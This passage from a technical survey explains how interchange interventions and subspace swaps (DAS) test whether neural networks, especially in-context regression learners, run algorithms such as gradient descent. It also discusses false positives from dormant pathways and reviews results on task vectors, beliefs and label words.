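Zhang and Li also recorded agreement with the base and with the source separately, which distinguishes a swap that does nothing from one that scrambles the computation. In regression, an experimenter can get similar information by fitting the altered outputs as a weighted sum of w_b·x and w_s·x. In the example above, the weights should be 0.5 and 0.25. Weights of 0.75 and 0 would mean that the swap had no effect, and weights of 0 and 0.75 would mean that it had replaced the base's answer with the source's.

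Unexpected outputs can also suggest a better hypothesis. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports swaps in a model that names the largest of several numbers. In one case, the source was (99, 61) and the base was (12, 61). After a swap at the position of the first number, the model answered 12, which is neither the source's answer (99) nor the base's (61). One explanation is that the swap transferred the information that the first number is larger, and the model then read that number from the base. Scoring by average distance from the expected answer, here 99, would have shown only a large error.

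### How many dimensions and how many tokens

An iterate in d dimensions consists of d independent numbers, so a linear code for it requires a subspace of at least d dimensions. A smaller subspace can transfer only part of the vector. If the iterates vary equally in all directions, the best swap of k dimensions removes a fraction k/d of the no-swap error. In the example above, the counterfactual error would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 at k = d/2 and reach 0 at k = d. An experimenter can run the search at several sizes and check for this linear decline. If the error keeps falling well beyond d, the network may encode the iterate nonlinearly or spread it over redundant copies. A subspace that is too large may also capture other variables. At the extreme, swapping the whole hidden state at every token just reproduces the source's output.

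A network can use more dimensions than the minimum. For Zhang and Li's task, rotations need at least three dimensions to represent the updates. Four of the six networks used three, and the other two used seven, made up of a three-dimensional part and a four-dimensional part. These two parts transferred the class reliably only when combined.

The approximate inverse M_k is a symmetric d × d matrix, so it has d(d+1)/2 independent entries. For d = 20 that is 210, compared with 20 for a vector. Storing all 210 at one token would use most of the 256-dimensional hidden state in Garg and colleagues' network.

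Each regression residual needs only one dimension, but in von Oswald and colleagues' construction the n residuals sit at n different tokens. The next step depends on the gradient Σ r_i x_i, so swapping the residual at one token changes only one of n terms. With 40 examples, that change could easily be mistaken for no effect. The experimenter should therefore swap all n residuals at once, using base and source prompts with the same number of examples. The algorithm's prediction must then combine the source's residuals with the base's inputs, because the swap leaves those inputs in place.

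Swapping the state at a single token can be misleading, as the counting networks show. Grant and colleagues replaced the entire hidden state of the latest token after the first layer of a two-layer transformer. In 96.4% of trials, the swap did not change the network's behavior. The network's output clearly depended on the number of demonstration tokens, but the latest token did not store a running count. The network appeared to recompute the answer at every step by adding up contributions from the earlier tokens, +1 for each demonstration and −1 for each response. When they aligned these contributions with the hidden states, IIA was 0.800. It rose to 0.935 for transformers trained with meaningless filler tokens, which made it harder to infer the count from a token's position.

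Swapping a random subset of tokens provides a stricter test. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) does this for networks that memorise and repeat a sequence. Each position in a target sequence is chosen with probability one half. The base is the target with random tokens at the chosen positions, and the source is the target with random tokens at all the others. Copying the representations of the chosen positions from source to base should make the network output the target, even though neither input contained all of it. For an in-context learner, an experimenter could swap the residuals at a random half of the tokens. If the learner runs gradient descent, its step should then use the source's residuals at those tokens and the base's at the rest. A network that stored the whole gradient at one token would respond differently.

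### Choosing the prompts

A pair of prompts is useful only if the possible explanations predict clearly different numbers. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of an algorithm that adds the first two of three numbers and then adds the third. The base (4, 2, 8) gives 6 and then 14, and the source (3, 9, 7) gives 12 and then 19. Replacing the base's intermediate sum with the source's changes the base's answer to 12 + 8 = 20. That is easy to distinguish from 14, the answer if the swap had no effect, but it is close to 19, the source's own answer. If the last number in the source were 70 instead of 7, the prediction would still be 20, but the source's answer would be 82.

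*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses only pairs for which the predicted output differs from the base's original output. With real numbers, almost every pair meets this condition, so the difference should also be large compared with the network's ordinary prediction error. This favours late swaps, because each gradient step after the swap shrinks the difference.

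The base and source prompts must also distinguish between closely related variables of the same algorithm. If the two prompts have the same inputs, swapping all the residuals gives the same next step as swapping the gradient, because the gradient is the sum of each residual times its input. The experimenter needs prompts with different inputs to tell which of the two variables a subspace holds.

Careful pairing of prompts seems to matter less for finding a subspace than for testing it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) varied how a search paired prompts on a multiple-choice task and found that curated pairs helped little on their own. Changing the pool of sources had a larger effect, lowering the score by 5.6 points. It is reasonable to search with many varied sources, then evaluate the result on new pairs that clearly distinguish the candidates.

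### How the vector is laid out in its subspace

Even a perfect swap of a whole subspace doesn't show how the network encodes the vector inside it. Suppose the subspace stores Bw, where B is a fixed invertible matrix. Swapping the subspace replaces Bw_b with Bw_s, and later layers decode w_s whatever B is. The same holds for a fixed nonlinear code, such as one that stores the cube of each component. DAS is inherently ambiguous in this way, because rotating the axes within the subspace doesn't change the swap.

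The ambiguity affects the choice between algorithms. If Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, gradient descent with the preconditioner ηΣ^{-1} is equivalent to plain gradient descent on the rescaled inputs Σ^{-1/2}x_i. The iterate is w in the first version and Σ^{1/2}w in the second. A subspace that holds one of these vectors also holds the other in different coordinates, so swapping the whole subspace can't show which description is correct.

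Finer interventions can test a proposed layout of the iterate within the subspace. The experimenter first fits a map from the subspace's coordinates to the iterate, using unaltered runs, and then uses the map to set the iterate to chosen values. In the earlier prompt with two examples and η = 0.3, the first iterate is (1.5, 0.9) and the prediction after the second step is 4.74. Gradient descent makes the following predictions for that prompt.

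- Changing one component: adding 1 to the first component raises the output by 0.5, to 5.24. Adding 1 to the second raises it by 0.1, to 4.84.
- Scaling: multiplying the iterate by 0, 1 and 2 gives 3.9, 4.74 and 5.58, which lie on a straight line.
- Adding a vector: adding (1, 0) raises the output by 0.5 whatever the labels are, as long as the inputs and the query stay the same.

Interpolating between the base's and the source's values is a good test for nonlinear codes. In the one-dimensional example, moving w_1 from 1 to 3 raises the prediction from 1.8 to 3.4, so the midpoint should give 2.6. If the network instead stores the cube of w_1, the midpoint of the stored values 1 and 27 is 14, which decodes to about 2.41 and gives a prediction of about 2.93. A full swap would give 3.4 whether the network stores w_1 or its cube. Interpolation can produce hidden states that never occur in ordinary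 runs, so a failure does not always mean the layout is wrong.

Grant and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer trained on a simplified counting task. Each token makes a known contribution to the attention sum, so they could add the contribution of an extra response or demonstration token without changing the sequence. This shifted the network's stopping point as predicted in 100% of cases. The result is stronger evidence about the arithmetic than a swap would give, because it shows that the network adds the contributions as well as using them.

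The ambiguity also appears in their results for recurrent networks that saw the same token in both phases of the task. Rotations aligned poorly with the single count. General linear maps reached an IIA above 0.95, but they did equally well for a rival algorithm that counts demonstrations and responses separately. During the response phase, the single count is the difference between these two counts, so a linear map can convert one description into the other.

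How a vector changes from step to step is further evidence of its layout. In the four networks with a three-dimensional subspace, Zhang and Li found that the average hidden states of the 20 classes lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron. Each input approximately rotated these averages, and the rotations combined the same way as the permutations. For gradient descent, the equivalent test would be whether the decoded iterate moves by η(b − S w_k) between steps.

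### Fixed and prompt-dependent preconditioners

A preconditioner stored in the trained weights is the same on every prompt, so swapping it between prompts changes nothing, whether or not the network uses it. An experimenter has to change the weights or the prompts instead.

In linear attention, the preconditioner A_k is part of the product of the key and query matrices, so the experimenter can edit it directly. Doubling it in one layer should double that layer's gradient step. Ahn and colleagues compared the learned matrices with the predicted ones without editing them. Their inputs had variances 1, 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and 1 along five directions, which they rotated at random for each training run. They measured how far a matrix was from a multiple of the identity, on a scale where 0 is an exact match. For A_k itself, this distance stayed constant during training, so the network was not learning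 plain gradient descent. For Σ^{1/2}A_kΣ^{1/2}, it fell towards zero, as it should if A_k is a multiple of Σ^{-1}. (A matrix exactly equal to Σ^{-1} would score about 0.78 on the first measure and 0 on the second.)

A softmax transformer has no such obvious place to edit, but changing the inputs can still reveal a fixed preconditioner. Suppose the inputs had variance 0.25 in one direction during training, and the fixed preconditioner multiplies the averaged gradient by 4 in that direction. If the variance is 0.3 on a long prompt, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2. A network that computed the ideal preconditioner from the prompt would multiply the gradient by 1/0.3 and leave almost no error. If the variance were 1, each step with the fixed preconditioner would multiply the error by −3, and the estimates would diverge. The smaller change is the better test, because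 many networks fail on very unfamiliar inputs for unrelated reasons.

Changing the prompt length is a similar test for a single layer that averages the gradient over the examples. With five dimensions, equal variances and 20 examples per prompt, Ahn and colleagues' formula gives a best step size of 20/26, or about 0.77. With 200 examples, the best step size is about 0.97, but a layer with a fixed preconditioner would still use 0.77.

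The preconditioner can be swapped if the network computes it from the prompt, as in GD++. The base and the source then need clearly different S. When all prompts come from the same input distribution, S/n varies little between long prompts. For Gaussian inputs, the measured variance in a given direction typically differs from its average by about 32% with 20 examples and 10% with 200. The swap is therefore more informative with short prompts, or with prompts whose covariance changes, as in Fu and colleagues' harder task. In GD++, the preconditioner is present only through the transformed inputs, so to insert the source's value, the experimenter has to apply the source's transformation to the base's original inputs and write the results into every token, including the query.

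A network can combine both kinds of preconditioner. When Ahn and colleagues also let each layer transform the inputs, training produced matrices A_k close to multiples of Σ^{-1} and a GD++ transformation that depends on the prompt. The matrices grew from the first layer to the third, which makes sense because the transformation evens out the inputs and so allows larger steps in later layers. A swap between prompts would test only the transformation, because Σ^{-1} is the same in both runs.

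An experimenter who doesn't know which kind a network uses can measure the preconditioner by changing the gradient. At the last step, adding a known vector v to the gradient should change the implied weights by A_k v. Repeating this for d independent vectors gives the whole matrix. If prompts with different S give the same matrix, the preconditioner is fixed, and if the matrix varies with S, the network computes it from the prompt. The measurement requires knowing where the network holds the gradient and how it lays out the gradient's components, so the tests of location and layout have to come first.

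## When does a swap mislead?

A swap can mislead by succeeding even though the network doesn't normally use the swapped part as the algorithm would (a false positive), or by failing even though the network does run the algorithm (a false negative).

### Pathways that are dormant in normal runs

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates a false positive in a network with three hidden units, h_1, h_2 and h_3. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h_2 + h_3, so the network copies its input through the third unit. The first unit also varies with the input but has no connection to the output, while the second is connected to the output but is always zero.

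Suppose an experimenter swaps the direction halfway between h_1 and h_2, with base 1 and source 5. The two hidden vectors, (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), differ along this direction only because of h_1, but the swap spreads the difference equally over h_1 and h_2. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 4 + 1 = 5. Swapping h_3 also gives 5, so the experimenter can't tell from the output that the first swap used a pathway that is inactive on every real input.

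DAS can find such directions because it selects them only by their effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues found one in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to pick the other name. The feed-forward network in layer 8 contributes almost nothing.

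Makelov and colleagues nevertheless ran DAS on the units of that feed-forward network. On new sentences, swapping the direction it found reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the feed-forward network's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Swapping all the units at once slightly increased the preference. When they ran DAS on the hidden state after layer 8 instead, all three swaps reduced the preference by more than 120%, so the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

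They expect misleading directions in most feed-forward layers between a layer that writes a variable and one that reads it. In GPT-2 Small, at least three quarters of the dimensions in such a layer have no effect on its output, so many directions could track the variable without affecting the output. Even after giving the layer random weights, they found a direction along which swaps were effective.

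Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They judge an algorithm by how well it predicts and controls the network's behaviour under interventions, and regard a direction that passes this test as a discovery about the network. They also dispute the evidence, because the swap in the feed-forward network flipped the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they count as a failure to find the variable.

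Their other objection is that removing the ineffective part of a direction is a poor test. In the three-unit network, it reduces the effect of swapping h_3, the right unit, by 80%. The same calculation for the misleading direction gives a reduction of only 60%, so the test favours the wrong one. If the experimenter rescales what remains to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, both directions keep their full effect. (Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the reduction larger, but it removes it.)

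The two sides agree on much. Both found the name's position in the hidden state after layer 8, and Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues. They differ mainly on what swaps are for. A dormant pathway is as good as any other for controlling a network, but a claim about which algorithm the network runs concerns its normal runs, so Makelov and colleagues' objection holds for that kind of claim.

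The low rate of flipped answers is also less reassuring for regression. If a swap moved every prediction 46.7% of the way to the algorithm's prediction, the squared error would fall by 72%, which could easily be mistaken for an approximate match.

The most useful control is to swap the whole component that contains the subspace. If swapping the subspace works but swapping the whole component does nothing, the subspace swap probably relies on a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the component could instead contain two subspaces whose effects normally cancel, but they think this is probably uncommon. They also recommend searching for the subspace in the hidden state, because everything earlier layers pass on at a token goes through it.

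### States that no prompt produces

A dormant direction stays constant on real prompts, so a swap that changes it creates a state that no real prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, argue that such divergent states are common. Suppose that the hidden states of one class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They prove that almost any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates contains some pair of states whose combination falls outside it. They also found divergent states with three common methods, including Boundless DAS on the price task described earlier.

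Whether the divergence matters depends on the claim. It doesn't undermine most claims if later layers don't respond to it. For example, if the next layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the product.

A swap misleads if it activates a hidden pathway. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, three units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. The third unit is zero on every natural input. The experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to the representation of a class B input. The score becomes positive, as intended, but only because the third unit has switched on.

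A divergent state can also behave as expected in one context but not in another. Grant and colleagues extend the same network with a context value and a third class, C. When the context value is below 0.75, the network still classifies the altered input as A. Between 0.75 and 1, it classifies the altered input as C, though it classifies no natural input as C in that range. An experimenter who tested only context values below 0.75 would miss this difference.

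To reduce the divergence, they add a term to the loss that DAS minimises. For each swap, they average the natural hidden states from prompts where the algorithm's variables already have the values the swap should produce. The term penalises the distance between the altered state and this average. On the price task, giving the term a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. On a synthetic task with ten classes, they trained the alignment using only a version of this term as the loss. This reduced their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the alignment transferred better to classes that the search had not seen. They caution that a smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, and that the method doesn't distinguish harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

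#### Impossible combinations in regression

For in-context regression, the natural states that this remedy needs may not exist. In the one-dimensional example, the base inputs are 1 and 0, and η = 0.2. After one gradient step, the estimate is 0.2 times the first label and the residual on the first example is 0.8 times that label, so the residual is always four times the estimate. But inserting w_1 = 3 into the base leaves a residual of 2, and no labels produce both values with these inputs.

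Gradient descent and Newton's iteration agree on every real prompt, so only a swap that creates an impossible combination can tell them apart.

An experimenter can still keep the combination close to natural ones by choosing sources whose iterates differ only slightly from the base's. Under gradient descent, halving the change to the iterate should halve its effect on the output. If large swaps match this prediction but small ones have no effect, a hidden pathway is likely. If only small swaps match, the network may approximate gradient descent only near the states that occurred in training.

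### Right answers from unnatural changes

The size of the change also matters in steering, which alters a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its hidden state. Steering may work without putting the model in the state it would naturally reach on the target task. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this for function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They started from prompts with shuffled demonstrations, such as English words paired with the wrong Spanish translations, and added a function vector at the last token to restore the task. They used translation in a Llama model and present-to-past-tense conversion in a Qwen model, with 64 new prompts for each.

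The reference for comparing the changes was an intervention that replaced the last token's hidden state, at the chosen layer and every later layer, with the one from the unshuffled prompt. The table shows how much of the reference effect each change produced.

| Change at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the function vector | 54% | 82% |
| Insert the hidden state from the unshuffled prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
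| Add the function vector, shrunk to the natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The natural size is the distance between the hidden states from the shuffled and unshuffled prompts. The full vectors were 77 times as long as the typical distance in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering therefore did not work by restoring the natural state at that layer. The result covers only one task and one layer per model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. They do not rule out that the model represents the task at other tokens or layers.

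The same paper describes a change that did behave like a change of state. Shih and colleagues trained a language model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then altered the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model's next state matched the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% when they altered a random subspace of the same size. When they kept the altered state but changed the next move, the next state changed accordingly, which would not happen if the alteration merely pushed the model towards one answer.

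This control carries over to regression, where the base's examples determine the next step. Inserting w_1 = 3 into the usual base raises the iterate by 2 and the prediction by 1.6, from 1.8 to 3.4. A base with the examples (1, 5) and (1, 5) has an iterate of 2 and a prediction of 3.2. Inserting w_1 = 3 there should give 3 + 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 3.8. A dormant pathway that added 0.8 times the change in the iterate to the output would also give 3.4 on the first base, but 4.0 on the second. An experimenter can therefore expose such a pathway by inserting the same iterate into prompts with different inputs.

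### Quantities that later layers recompute

A swap can give a false negative when later layers recompute the swapped quantity. In an in-context learner, attention can reread the example pairs unless earlier layers have overwritten them, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, where residuals replace the labels. A later layer that rereads the pairs could restore the base's estimate and erase the swap. Makelov and colleagues similarly note that the network may store a second copy of the variable, or that backup components may become active only when something changes the first copy.

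*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) provides suggestive evidence from language models that write out additions step by step. Dalton blocked a model's attention to the sentence in which it applied a carry. This changed the digit in that column hardly more often than blocking a random sentence did. Dalton suspected that the model was recovering the carry from the previous sentence, where it had computed the carry, so Dalton blocked both sentences. In the final version of the model, this changed the digit significantly more often than blocking a random pair of sentences did. But blocking both also disturbed other digits and sometimes prevented the model from finishing, so the effect may not come from the carry alone.

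Recomputation is a particular problem for regression because swapping w_1 should also have no effect if the network runs Newton's iteration. If the prediction stays at 1.8, the network may be running Newton's iteration, it may have recomputed the estimate, or the experimenter may have swapped the wrong part. Evidence for Newton's iteration has to come from another swap that succeeds, such as one that replaces the approximate inverse.

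Blocking attention to the examples is an unsuitable control here because gradient descent needs the examples for its next step. Repeating the swap at every later layer is also unsuitable because, as in Shih and colleagues' reference, the last replacement would determine the output regardless of what the network had computed before it.

A better control uses prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. Let v be a vector perpendicular to every input in the base prompt. Adding v to the iterate leaves all the regression residuals unchanged, so later gradient steps don't correct it. If the model runs gradient descent, its output for a query x should therefore change by v·x, however many steps remain. With the single example input (1, 0) and the query (2, 1), adding (0, 1) to the iterate should raise the prediction by 1. A layer that recomputed the estimate from the pairs would remove this change.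 A pathway that simply adds the inserted vector to the output would also produce the change, so the experimenter needs the test with different inputs as well.

### Variables that the swap misses

A swap can also fail because it covers only part of the variable. Wu and colleagues report an example in GPT-2 Small. DAS found the name's position in the combined output of layer 8's attention heads, with an IIA of about 48%. The IIA was 0% for each head alone and below 20% for the two most important heads together. An experimenter who tested the heads one at a time would have concluded that none of them was involved.

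The control is to add heads, tokens or layers to the swap until it works, then leave them out one at a time. In regression, the size of the error can also show what the swap missed. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, inserting w_1 = 3 means changing both the query slot and the residuals, which gives a prediction of 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.4. If only the query slot is changed, the second layer still uses the base's residual of 4, and the prediction is 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.8. Changing only the residuals gives 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4. An output of 3.8 or 1.4 is a reason to look for more locations before rejecting gradient descent.

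### Searches that find no general map

Even an experimenter who looks in the right place may not find an alignment map that works on new prompts. Dalton tried to swap carries in two versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after all its training. Dalton chose base and source problems that had opposite carries into one column and for which the swap should change only that column's digit. Dalton then trained Boundless DAS on some pairs of problems and tested it on 64 new pairs. The learned swap produced the complete predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in the earlier version and eight pairs (12.5%) in the later one. Copying the activations of eight tokens at one layer, without a learned map, never worked.

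Linear probes could still decode the carries from both versions. The models may represent carries without using them in this way, or the representation may be nonlinear or spread over more places than the swaps covered. Dalton also says that the search may have failed or that carries may be the wrong variable. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, so they are weak evidence that the models add without carries.

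The result also depends on the pairs used in the search. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfits when it trains on sentences with only a few names. In another experiment, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the source's answer. A good score on the training pairs but a poor score on new ones points to overfitting, while a poor score on both means the search found no map.

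To interpret a failed search, an experimenter can run the same search on a network known to contain the variable. For regression, von Oswald and colleagues' construction is such a network. DAS would fail on it because, as described earlier, no single rotation transfers the iterate on all prompts. If a search fails on this network, its failure on a trained transformer is not evidence against gradient descent.

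## What have interventions on in-context learners found?

An in-context learner has to summarize the task from the examples in its prompt and then apply that summary to the query. In regression, the summary is an estimate of w. In other settings, it may be a set of probabilities over possible tasks or a belief about a hidden state. An experimenter can test whether the model uses a proposed summary by replacing it and checking whether the answer changes to match. To test whether a particular algorithm produces the summary, the experimenter replaces an intermediate result, such as an early iterate, the regression residuals or the approximate inverse, and checks whether the final estimate changes as it would under that algorithm.

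Swapping the final estimate has the same effect under gradient descent and Newton's iteration, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, so only a test of the procedure can distinguish them. Most of the following studies test the estimate.

### Swapping one task for another

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state of a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before it. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. Every training sequence came from one of K chains chosen before training, so a network could predict well by memorising the K tables and inferring from the prompt which one to use. It could instead estimate the transition probabilities from the prompt alone, which also works for new chains. Networks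 trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised. Networks trained on more chains learned to generalise, but with up to roughly 7,000 chains they would eventually memorise if training continued.

In the memorising networks, the early layers turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ(s_{i−1}, s_i), and the second attention layer averages these vectors:

φ_n = (1/n) Σ λ(s_{i−1}, s_i).

A feed-forward network then combines this average, the task vector, with the current state to predict the next one. Such an average is enough to identify the chain. If the k-th entry of λ were the log-probability of a transition under chain k, then the k-th entry of nφ_n would be the log-likelihood of the whole sequence under that chain.

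Gibson and colleagues copied the task vector from a sequence of chain B into a sequence of chain A, and the network then predicted with B's transition probabilities. Suppose state 3 usually leads to state 5 in chain A and to state 8 in chain B. If A's sequence ends in state 3, the altered network should predict 8 regardless of which state ended B's sequence, which would not happen if the intervention merely copied the answer from B's sequence.

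This swap supports the claim that the network identifies the chain and then uses what it has memorised about that chain. The copied vector was the complete output of an attention layer, so dormant directions are less of a concern than they would be in a swap of a learned subspace. But the swap starts with a finished task vector, so it doesn't test how the network built that vector.

### Setting the estimate to a chosen mixture

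Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, ran a finer version of this test, and one of their tasks was linear regression. They trained a 16-layer transformer on six-dimensional problems with label noise of variance 0.25. All the prompts came from just three weight vectors, w_1, w_2 and w_3. The best prediction for a query x is then Σ α_k w_k·x, where α_k is the probability of w_k given the examples. If the three are equally likely beforehand,

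α_k is proportional to exp(−2 Σ (y_i − w_k·x_i)²).

Yan and colleagues defined the task vector for w_k as the average hidden state on long prompts from that task, minus the average over all tasks. The three task vectors sum to zero, so they lie in a plane. On ordinary prompts, the part of the hidden state in this plane was close to an average of the task vectors weighted by approximately α_k. At every position, they replaced that part with an average of the task vectors under randomly drawn weights. If the network uses this part of the hidden state as its estimate, it should then give the prediction for the new weights.

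The root-mean-square distance between the network's output and this prediction fell from 2.8 without the intervention to 1.1 with it, which reduced the squared error by about 85%. The match is approximate, because the remaining error is more than twice the standard deviation of the label noise. The researchers also trained smaller networks on rolls of biased dice and on Markov chains, again with three tasks each. For these networks they measured the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. It fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains.

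A control kept the plane but changed which point in it represented which task, either by relabelling the task vectors or by rotating them within the plane. The divergence then stayed between 0.14 and 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the correct assignment. Intervening in the right plane is therefore not enough without the right vectors.

The regression result supports a specific claim, that this network averages over three memorised weight vectors in proportion to their probabilities. Gradient descent, Newton's iteration and ridge regression aren't serious candidates here, because a network that knows the three possible answers only has to choose between them. Nor does the intervention test how the network obtains the probabilities. It could add up the squared errors of each w_k example by example, or it could compute S and b first and use

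Σ (y_i − w_k·x_i)² = Σ y_i² − 2 w_k·b + w_k^T S w_k.

Both methods give the same α_k, and the intervention overwrites the result in either case.

#### Tasks the network has not seen

A network that can handle any weight vector is closer to the learners that Garg and colleagues studied. To train one, Yan and colleagues made three common tasks 90% of the training data and divided the rest among many rare tasks. With enough rare tasks, the networks also did well on new tasks. A plane can't represent a six-dimensional estimate, so for new tasks the network must also use directions outside the plane in its hidden state.

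To test this, the researchers first removed the part of the hidden state that lies in the plane of the three common tasks. They then searched for a second subspace, orthogonal to the plane, that mattered for rare tasks, and removed the part in that subspace instead. The table gives the increase in loss as a percentage of the improvement that the context normally brings. At 100%, the context no longer helps, and above 100%, the loss is higher than it would be without the context.

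| Task | Plane removed, common tasks | Plane removed, new tasks | Second subspace removed, common tasks | Second subspace removed, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dice | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% |
| Markov chains | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% |
| Regression | 83.6% | −1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% |

Removing random subspaces of the same size raised the loss by at most 3.0%. The network therefore depends on different directions for familiar and new tasks.

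The second subspace also linearly encodes statistics of the prompt, which for regression means the ridge solution. This result comes closest to the candidate algorithms, but it doesn't favour any of them, because gradient descent and Newton's iteration would both reach the same solution when applied to the ridge loss. The intervention on this subspace was also rather blunt. Yan and colleagues subtracted more than the whole component, which reverses its direction instead of setting it to zero and may produce states that no prompt does. Inserting another prompt's ridge estimate and comparing the output with the one that estimate implies would be a better test, even of whether the network uses the estimate. They acknowledge that the subspace does not explain how the network generalises.

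### Replacing beliefs

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained transformers on sequences produced by two simulated agents that respond to each other. Each agent has a hidden memory state, and to predict the next symbol, an observer needs a belief about each agent, meaning a probability for each of its possible hidden states given the sequence so far. The network is an in-context learner only in a broad sense, because the agents' rules were the same in every sequence and it had to infer hidden states but not learn a new rule.

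Linear probes recovered both beliefs from separate subspaces, with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then took the belief about one agent from a different sequence and wrote it into that agent's subspace, leaving the other agent's belief unchanged. The target was the prediction a Bayesian observer would make with this combination of beliefs. On average over five training runs, the intervention closed about 98% of the gap in KL divergence between an edit with no effect and the target. The figure was the same when the gap was measured from an unrelated sequence. Mixing the old and new beliefs in varying proportions gave intermediate predictions.

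These numbers are much better than the regression ones. The target combines two sequences, so neither sequence alone would have produced it. The result supports the claim that these networks predict from separate Bayesian beliefs about the agents, although Ehrlich and colleagues could not steer every process they tried this way.

The score covers only the next symbol, so it tests how a belief determines a prediction but not how the belief changes over time. In the textbook algorithm, the new belief is the old one multiplied by a matrix that depends on the latest symbols, then rescaled to sum to one. To test whether a network does this, an experimenter could insert a belief, let the network process another symbol, and check whether the next belief is the correct update of the inserted one. It may well not be, because a transformer can recompute its belief at every position from all the previous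 symbols, as the counting transformers described earlier seemed to do with their counts.

When the learner has to act, a belief is also only part of its algorithm. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) studied transformers that had to identify one of four hidden targets. Before answering, a network could pay for noisy observations from several tools. The best strategy updates the probability of each target by Bayes' rule and plans ahead, accounting for how each observation will affect later choices. A short-sighted strategy makes the same updates but considers the value of only one more observation.

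The researchers trained some networks on the final outcome and others on a reward for immediate progress. They then compared the networks' choices in 1,024 situations where a planner and a short-sighted strategy choose differently. Networks trained on the outcome matched the planner in 88.7% of cases and the short-sighted strategy in 8.1%. Those trained on immediate progress matched the planner in 11.4% and the short-sighted strategy in 86.5%. Yet probes decoded the targets' probabilities with similar errors from both kinds of network.

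The researchers varied the training reward and drew this evidence from the networks' actions and from probes. It doesn't show that either kind of network uses the decoded probabilities, and Wu and colleagues caution that probes do not identify a unique internal algorithm. A swap would help test whether the networks use these probabilities. If both kinds do, inserting the same probabilities into both should still lead to different choices wherever the two strategies disagree.

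### Answers and evidence in language models

With a language model, experimenters usually can't list the possible tasks or calculate the ideal belief, but they can still test whether a hidden state holds the model's answer. In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu used interchange interventions to separate how the model works out an answer from how it chooses the word for it.

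For instance, the task in both prompts is to decide whether one sentence implies another. The source prompt uses the labels "true" and "false", while the base prompt has different sentences and uses "cat" for true and "dog" for false. The model answers "true" on the source and "dog" on the base. The experimenters copy the hidden state of the last token, at one layer, from the source to the base. If this state holds the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the label words, the later layers should turn it into "cat", which the model doesn't answer to either prompt without the intervention.

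In Gemma-7B, an open language model, swaps in layers 1 to 17 mostly left the answer at "dog". Swaps in layers 18 to 20 changed it to "cat", or the corresponding label, in at least 70% of cases for nearly all sets of label words. In later layers, the answer increasingly became "true", the source's own word, presumably because the model had already computed its output word by then. For comparison, the experimenters also swapped states between two prompts that both used "true" and "false", to measure how well a swap at a given layer works when the labels don't change. They report similar patterns for three other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and for classifying sentiment and news topics.

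The result supports a two-stage account in which the model first represents the answer and then translates it into the prompt's label words. It is strong evidence for the order of the stages but doesn't show how the first one works. Gemma may have learned during training how to judge whether one sentence implies another, and may use the examples only to identify the task and the label words, without running a learning algorithm such as gradient descent.

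An answer may also be easier to move than a task. *Single-Position Intervention Fails (2026)* reports that intervening at a single layer and token position does not transfer the identity of the task in few-shot prompts, and suggests that models distribute it over several positions. This is compatible with Tao and colleagues' result, since by the last token the model may have combined the task and the question into an answer. (Function-vector steering can restore a task from the last token, but, as described earlier, it took vectors many times the natural size.)

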